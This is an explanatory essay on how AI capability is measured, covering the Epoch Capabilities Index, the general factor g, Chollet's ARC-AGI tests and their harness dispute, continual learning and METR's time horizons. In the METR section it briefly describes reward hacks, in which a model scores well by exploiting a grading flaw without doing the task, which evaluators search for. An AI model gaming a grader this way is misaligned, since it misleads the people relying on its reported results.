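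No exponent suits every purpose, because different tasks need different abilities. A system that can't remember last week would fail at managing a department but could still translate a contract. Someone deciding whether to use a system would learn more from its ten separate scores than from any average of them.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on benchmark results rather than a theory of the mind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built it on the framework from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The framework can also be used to detect an acceleration in AI progress.

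According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score that a model should get on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, using only the scores. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a certain benchmark, the fit makes that benchmark difficult. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable as long as other models link the tests they took.

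WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well and then saturates quickly.

The scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to these. It put Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162.5. On a benchmark where GPT-5 scores 50%, a model at that level should score about 93% if the benchmark's slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's and 73% if it is as shallow as WeirdML's.

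These comparisons include only models, so the ECI can't show how large the gap to human-level intelligence is. Adding people would not be simple, because a single scale has to rank benchmarks in the same order of difficulty for everyone. Most adults find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but would do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, and many models have shown the reverse pattern.

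The ECI can be broken down by subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes recalculating a model's capability from its mathematics or software benchmarks alone, while keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. Suppose a model scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Its mathematics results are then those expected of a model that scores 170 overall, and its software results are those expected of a model that scores 164 overall. The higher mathematics score does not mean that the model is closer to human level in mathematics than in software. Such scores also cannot show that AI in general is improving faster at mathematics, because the method rescales every subject to rise at the same overall pace.

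Small differences may also be noise. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, a leading model of April 2026, ran from 159.0 to 164.9 on the general index, and subject scores use fewer benchmarks. The two-point shortfall in software in the example could easily be chance. A difference that recurs over several generations is more convincing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models did better on software than their general score predicted. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since it was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

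Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that combined leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise, so it is unclear when a higher rank reflects greater capability.

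### A general factor, or shared training

Adding up test scores makes most sense if the tests have something in common, as cognitive tests do for people. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying variable, g, to explain this. Researchers usually measure the strength of g with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. For people, it typically captures 40% to 60% of that variation.

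*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates two meanings of g. One is the statistical pattern of correlations between test scores, which nobody seriously disputes. The other is a real capacity that causes those correlations, and psychologists have argued for a century about whether it exists. The same correlations would arise if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities, or if abilities helped one another to develop.

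Benchmark scores show the same statistical pattern, often more strongly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, the first component captured 90% of the variance. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models.

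Part of this comes from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI points out that such models differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks that cover a long period. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component still captured 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive. So the general factor doesn't come only from newer models being better at everything.

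Shared training could still explain why scores on different tasks rise together. All the big language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers aim at many of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the training each one needs.

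There is some evidence for each. Early language models, trained only to predict fairly uncurated web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, which suggests a deep ability. But developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less need to do if general improvement were enough. Epoch AI also found a second, weaker component in its benchmark data, with positive weight on tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weight on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which gave it the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world.

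A better test would be to see whether an ability that no developer has trained for improves along with the others, but outsiders can't easily identify one without access to the training data.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the next few months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Saturation could also produce the decline, since models that all score near the top of a benchmark differ mainly by noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. When Krakauer analyses all the models together, the first component still captures 93% of the variance.

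Krakauer's second piece of evidence is also weaker than it looks. Removing the general component from the five-benchmark data left seven of the ten correlations negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had concealed. But the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and any five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25.

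The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53). These two pairs were also the most closely correlated after the correction for time. This suggests that there are narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as in people, although the groups are less certain than the general factor. Larger studies also disagree about these groups. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses how to evaluate AI, contrasts Ilić's single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and others that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

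Even a very strong general factor cannot measure an ability that every model lacks, because factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, and there are none if all of them score zero. Models' scores could be perfectly correlated across all the benchmarks even if no model could store a new memory. The correlations therefore justify using the ECI to summarise results on the kinds of benchmark it contains, but not expecting the same level of performance elsewhere.

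### Human tests and machine test-takers

Intelligence tests and professional exams leave out abilities that nearly every adult has. Few measure whether someone can remember this morning's conversation or work on one job for a month without forgetting its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues add some of the missing abilities, including common sense, avoiding invented facts and remembering a user's preferences. But their tasks are still mostly short and separate, and much of what people do with their intelligence takes weeks.

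According to the *ADELE technical blog*, psychologists needed decades of research to establish which tests cover human intelligence. AI may need a different set of tests, just as children and adults need different ones.

Reaction time also means something different in a machine than in a person. Some psychologists think g is largely the speed or efficiency with which the brain processes information, so they can treat a quick response as indirect evidence of g. A language model's response time depends heavily on the chips it runs on and how many other people are using them. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, so the same trained model could gain or lose points when it moves to different hardware. Other testing conditions matter too. Aguilera Briones notes that phrases such as "better than the average human" do not specify the access and effort allowed, such as whether either side may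 look things up.

The battery can be unfair to people as well. A deaf professor who doesn't speak would lose most of the points for auditory processing and some for working memory, and so couldn't reach 100%. Nobody would conclude that the professor lacks general intelligence. A score of 100% therefore can't be required for human-level ability, though it may be enough to show it.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reasonably reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, then human abilities are the right things to test, even if a machine's abilities are organised quite differently. Testing each ability separately also reveals weaknesses that would be missed if a system solved a complicated task in a roundabout way.

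As with professional exams, though, researchers have to measure separately how well the score predicts other things for machines. In people, research has linked g to job performance, education and even health, and independently built test batteries produce general factors that correlate with one another above 0.95. There is reason for caution with machines because, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, the two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both fell short of the organisation's standard for an employee when it tried them on its own work.

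## Learning new tasks and keeping what was learned

Exams and test batteries measure what a system can do when tested, but not how much practice it needed to get there, which some researchers think matters more. If two employees use their company's software equally well, but one learned it in a week and the other in a year, most people would expect the faster learner to cope better when the software changes. François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this idea. The ARC-AGI puzzles and games that followed from it are among the best-known attempts to measure the gap between AI and people.

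### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper in which Chollet set out the definition, describes intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The scope is the set of tasks that count, and for human-like intelligence these are tasks that matter to people. The efficiency depends on three other quantities:

- Priors are whatever the system already knows about a task before it starts to learn it.
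- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Repeating something it has already absorbed doesn't count.
- Generalization difficulty is how far good performance in the test goes beyond what the system's starting knowledge and its practice examples would give it.

Chollet measures all three by the lengths of computer programs. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it gets X for free. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, B the system before it starts learning, and R the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples. Then

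priors P = [H(S) − H(S | B)] / H(S)

generalization difficulty G = H(S | R, B) / H(S)

Experience, E, adds up how much each new piece of data shortens the part of S that the system still lacks, again as a fraction of H(S). Each task then contributes roughly

skill × G / (P + E)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in its scope, weighted by how much each task matters.

Suppose the shortest good program for playing some game is 1,000 bits long. One system's starting knowledge accounts for 400 of these bits, practice supplies another 300, and the system has to work out the last 300. With skill set at 1, it scores 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.43. A second system has trained on thousands of similar games, so its starting knowledge accounts for 900 bits, practice supplies 50, and it has to work out only 50. It plays equally well but scores 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05.

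The second system scores so low because its developers supplied most of its skill in advance, which Chollet says they can do by writing knowledge into the program by hand or by adding training data. In the extreme case, a program stores a good response to every situation it has met and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game without getting better at handling something unfamiliar. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

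The definition counts information as a prior only if it helps with the task, so the trillions of words in a language model's training data count against it only where they make the task easier. A fair test therefore needs tasks on which that data is of little use.

The formula can't be used to score real systems, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests and doesn't claim it is the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. The formula also gives less credit for skill that comes from extensive training, which makes little sense to someone who only wants the task done. A company that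 needs its accounts prepared has no reason to care how many examples the system trained on, unless the accounting rules change and the system has to learn the new ones.

### From puzzles to games

The first test, ARC-AGI-1 (short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), came out with the paper. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. To make the comparison between people and machines fair, the puzzles avoid words, numerals and symbols such as arrows. They require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the idea that objects persist, simple counting and basic geometry.

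Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists removing everything except the largest structure as one kind of rule. The first example in such a puzzle might have a big red square and two small shapes, one blue and one green, in the input, and only the red square in the output. The rule could be to keep whatever is red, keep squares or keep the largest shape. In the second example, a big green L remains and a small red square disappears, so of these rules only the last fits. The solver can then apply it to a new grid in which the largest shape is yellow. Since every puzzle has a different rule, remembering the answer to this one helps little with the next.

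According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the latest test in the series, people take about 30 seconds over a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. Language models still do badly when they answer without reasoning first. Scores rose in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering and one competitor reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve.

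ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry that year solved 24% of the puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both sets by July 2026.

It is unclear how much of this progress came from better learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it didn't mention ARC in the prompt or specify which number stood for which colour, yet the model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning. Even if no private test questions leak, a developer can have a model repeatedly invent puzzles, solve them, check the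 answers and train on the successful reasoning until it has covered most of the kinds of puzzle that exist. In Chollet's terms, this raises the model's priors, so the score no longer measures what he intended.

A good ARC-AGI-1 score doesn't by itself show that a system is even general-purpose, because a narrow system can earn one. Researchers at Cognizant, a technology services company, trained a tiny model of 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and training and answering took a little over four hours on a single chip. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored about 17%. A good score is better evidence when the system wasn't built or prepared for the test.

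ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal, so they have to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The first level of each game serves as an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

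Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that learn unknown environments, notes that neither hidden set is available for general academic use, so outside researchers have to use the public games. The public games are easier and much less informative. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves recorded from people.

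The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% figure therefore means that some untrained people can solve each game at the first attempt, though an average person would fail at some of them.

### How the score works

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as success. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

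(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

When the person needs 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 gets (10/100)² = 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that exploring without a plan is heavily penalized, because every wasted move lowers a ratio that is then squared. To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the person, when finishing the level would have earned only 4%.

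Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An AI that completes the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as a person on those levels, it scores 10%.

The scoring rule has changed slightly since launch, when h came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the April version of the technical report, h comes from the upper median of the players who finished the level, such as the third-best of five. That version also gives a little extra credit for beating the human figure, though a game's score still can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

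Because of the squaring, the score is not the share of games that a system can solve. Alberto reads GPT-5.6's 7.8% as solving fewer than one game in ten, but a system that finished every level of every game with 3.6 times as many actions as a person would get the same score. Squaring also makes progress look more sudden than it is. If that system cut its actions to 1.26 times the human number, its score would rise from 7.8% to 63%. Anyone extrapolating from these scores should first convert them into less distorted measures, such as levels completed and actions per level.

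### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* explains some of the failures, drawing on the foundation's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what single actions did but not how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy the picture in the corner. The models also mistook the games for ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 guessed that one game might be Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory.

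These failures soon became less common. The table gives the main results of 2026. The "standard" column shows results with the foundation's usual harness, and the last column shows results with harnesses that preserve the model's reasoning between moves.

| Reported | Model | Standard | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
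| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that on 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It turned each unfamiliar game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play, which is almost exactly what the earlier models had failed to do.

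With the standard harness, the test was cheaper to run when Astra reasoned more. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,090, while at maximum effort it scored 62.7% for $26,098. A model that reasons longer about each move needs fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model.

### The harness dispute

The standard harness sends the model the current state of the game and prompts it for an action. After every move, the model loses all its reasoning except any notes it wrote down to carry forward. The other kind, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses features of the AI company's own interface to keep the model's internal reasoning available from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long, which is called compaction.

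The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on other games. In one variant of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The human insight built into the harness applied to certain kinds of game and didn't transfer to others.

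OpenAI objected in July that the standard harness put its model at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction and got 38.3%, five times the official score. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the setup around it. ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair. Chollet then conceded much of OpenAI's point, accepting general settings that any customer can use but still ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said that letting each company use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he could accept as long as the settings and costs were reported.

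The argument resumed when Astra scored 99.9%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin also criticises news reports, including an earlier one in the same publication, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

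That last criticism is right, but the headline of Constantin's article goes too far. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, so most of the increase from there to 99.9% presumably comes from the newer model, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI ran the earlier test itself. Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter supplies no ideas about the games and only preserves the model's own reasoning. A person who forgot everything but their notes after each move would also play badly, and that would not be a fair test of their reasoning.

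The standard score is still informative because it depends on how well a model selects what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 does this better than GPT-6.2 Astra, at least in these games. For someone choosing a product, the adapter score is closer to the performance they would get.

Researchers also disagree about why weaker systems fail. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend on perception, meaning how well a model turns a grid of numbers into shapes and positions, rather than on planning. Based on the Duke result, the foundation had concluded the opposite, because Opus 4.6 received the games in the usual format and could still solve one of them with the right strategy. That shows perception wasn't an absolute barrier in that game, but it may still have been a problem in many others.

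### Why a perfect score is not AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they are much smaller than the commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. The best, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative, reached 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. According to a winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen came second, 1.4 points behind, and a team from the chipmaker Nvidia was almost 12 points behind Chen. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

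ARC-AGI-2 is now effectively saturated, and so is ARC-AGI-3 for the best models with a provider adapter. But the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming AGI has arrived. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3's games test a small part of that range of skills. They are short, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and everything the player needs is on the screen.

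At launch, Chollet said that a true AGI would be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 because ordinary people can. This implies that a system that fails the test isn't AGI, but not that a system that passes is. The foundation had taken the same position before any model did well, so it doesn't seem to have moved the goalposts in response to better scores. Its technical report from April, when the best score was 0.5%, describes the remaining gap as a moving target that would require new versions of the test.

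Developers could also have generated similar games to train their models on, as they may have done with puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The foundation tried to prevent this by making the private games different in kind from the public ones and checking that no two games have much in common. This makes such preparation harder but not impossible, and only the developers know what their models trained on. However, a model that had learned only the usual tricks of such games would probably not beat the median person on 96% of levels, so the result is strong evidence of quick learning in this kind of environment.

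It also counts against a claim in the foundation's April report that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, works only in domains where the model has plenty of knowledge and where its answers could be checked automatically during training. The private games were supposed to fall outside any such domain. Unless Astra's training covered similar games, AI reasoning works in more domains than the report claimed.

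ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. This is far from the original puzzles. Faisal reports that the organisers cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as a product of the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. Most people will never have an idea of that kind. If the new test is also hard for untrained people, a low score will be weaker evidence of a gap between AI and an ordinary person than a low score on the earlier tests was.

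### Learning that lasts

The three ARC-AGI tests don't measure continual learning, which means learning from experience after training and keeping what was learned. People do this all the time. Astra can master a game in one session, but if it is given the same game the next day without its saved notes or history, it has to start again. Whatever it learns exists only in its context, the text and other data that the model can take into account at one time. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage reflected the same limitation.

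Chollet's definition deliberately leaves this out. For simplicity, the 2019 paper assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in priors, though it says the formulas could be extended to lifelong learning. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't even require a system to remember a whole game. Tufa Labs' The Duck, an agent that won a prize at an earlier stage of the competition, continually deletes its oldest messages so that it can keep playing, according to ARC Prize, and retains only its instructions and the recent history.

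The best-known argument that this limits AI's usefulness at work is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with jobs such as editing transcripts. They did passably at first but never got better. In his view, employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and raw intelligence matters less. An employer can't give a model general feedback and expect it to improve over six months, and can only keep rewriting the instructions.

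Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone. Normally a student blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt. When it goes wrong, the teacher writes down what happened, and the next student has to read the notes and play perfectly the first time. This won't work however good the notes are, because much of the skill can't be put into words.

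If Patel is right, a model could start out better than a new employee at almost every task and still be worth less after a few months. He also thinks solving the problem would have a very large effect, because copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they had learned, which people can't do.

### The argument from sample efficiency

A related argument is that AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill. Someone who practised Dota 2 for eight hours a day for ten years would have played for about 29,000 hours. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play come to nearly 400 million hours, more than 13,000 times as much. The gap is similar for language models. A person who heard and read 50,000 words a day would take in about 550 million words in thirty years, while OpenAI's public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra lists more than ten trillion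 tokens of text.

For subjects with plenty of text, developers can make up for this inefficiency by supplying more data. But many other skills have too few written or recorded examples. Psychotherapy sessions are private, for example, so very few transcripts exist, and much of a merger negotiation also happens in private. If a system needs thousands of times as many examples as a person, there may never be enough. Jobs also change, so a system that learns slowly will always be behind.

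The comparison isn't entirely fair to language models, because people start with priors from evolution and learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words. A language model's training also covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which is more than any person learns in thirty years.

More importantly, the figures describe how much data it takes to set a model's parameters. Once trained, the model can learn from very little data. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, which is the kind of efficiency critics had said such systems lacked. So it is no longer plausible that these systems can't learn anything from a few examples. The argument still applies to skills that are too large to fit in a model's context or too hard to describe there, because the model has to learn them in its parameters, where learning is slow.

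### Can memory outside the model do the job?

People who think continual learning is a minor obstacle usually suggest one of three substitutes. The simplest is a longer context. If a model could read everything that had happened in its job, it would not need to change its parameters. This works well for a few hours of conversation, but experience fills a context quickly. One screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, a million-token context would fill after about 240 screens. The Duke group, led by Alexis Fox, avoided this limit by storing a complete record outside the model and letting the model search it by writing code. The work won first place in the competition's paper track.

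Written notes are the second substitute, and the harness results show roughly how much relying on them lowers scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only the notes it kept, compared with 98.6% at the same effort setting with its reasoning preserved and compaction for longer games. The models are also getting better at taking notes, since the best score with the standard harness rose to 81.2% in the next three months, although some of that gain may come from better overall play.

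These games suit written notes unusually well, though, because their rules are exact and can be written in a few lines of logic, as Astra did. Patel's saxophone is the opposite case, and most office work probably falls between the two. A note can record that a client wants figures in euros, but it is harder to write down how to tell when that client is annoyed. How soon AI can replace experienced employees therefore depends partly on how much of their knowledge would fit into good notes.

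The third substitute is to retrain the model on what happened while people were using it. This does change the parameters, but a neural network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on new facts, their model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. When they updated only a small number of memory entries chosen for their relevance to the new facts, the model learned just as much and the score fell by 11%. So severe forgetting isn't inevitable, although learning a list of facts is much easier than learning a job.

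AI companies can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, and they already release improved models every few months. But a general update improves the model for the average user without teaching it how a particular office works, and many customers wouldn't want their records used to train a model their competitors also use.

How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Chollet's definition requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a person can, including skills that take years of practice, so a system that can't build on its experience falls short. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, for which searchable records and good notes might be enough. A direct test would be to give an agent and a newly hired person the same job for six months and compare how much each improved. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the question, because the people whose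 play set its human baseline had at most 30 minutes for each game.

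## How long a task a system can complete, and how reliably

A project at work can take days or weeks, far longer than a game in ARC-AGI-3. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests AI systems on longer tasks. It reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

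A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Claude Fable 5.2 can run for days on an engineering project, but neither the running time nor the total amount of work shows its time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Each step of what METR considers a long task depends on the ones before, as in debugging a program where every fix exposes another fault.

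### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first needs tasks of known length. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026) gives examples from both ends of the range in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The easiest tasks are factual questions about a programming language, which take people a few seconds. One of the hardest, repairing the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, takes them about 30 hours.

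METR times most of the tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

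Next, METR runs the model in a harness six times on each task. Staff search the results for reward hacks, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the task, and rescore runs where necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

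where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour, and should succeed at 20% of tasks that take 16 hours.

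This curve has the same form as the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Here, log h is the model's capability and log t is the task's difficulty. Difficulty comes from timing people rather than from other models' scores, so the result is in units of time, which have a meaning outside AI.

### Seven years of doubling

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the models that led the field when they came out. The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 come from an earlier version of the suite.

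| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
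| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours | |

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision gave the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

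Part of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 onward and 109 days from 2024 onward. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall but says it probably draws on a slightly different range of difficulty. Progress sped up after 2023 on both suites, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

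### When the tasks run out

METR's measure has no maximum score, so it saturates differently from most benchmarks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. When a model starts solving the hardest tasks in the suite, few tasks remain to set an upper bound on the estimate, and the confidence interval becomes very wide.

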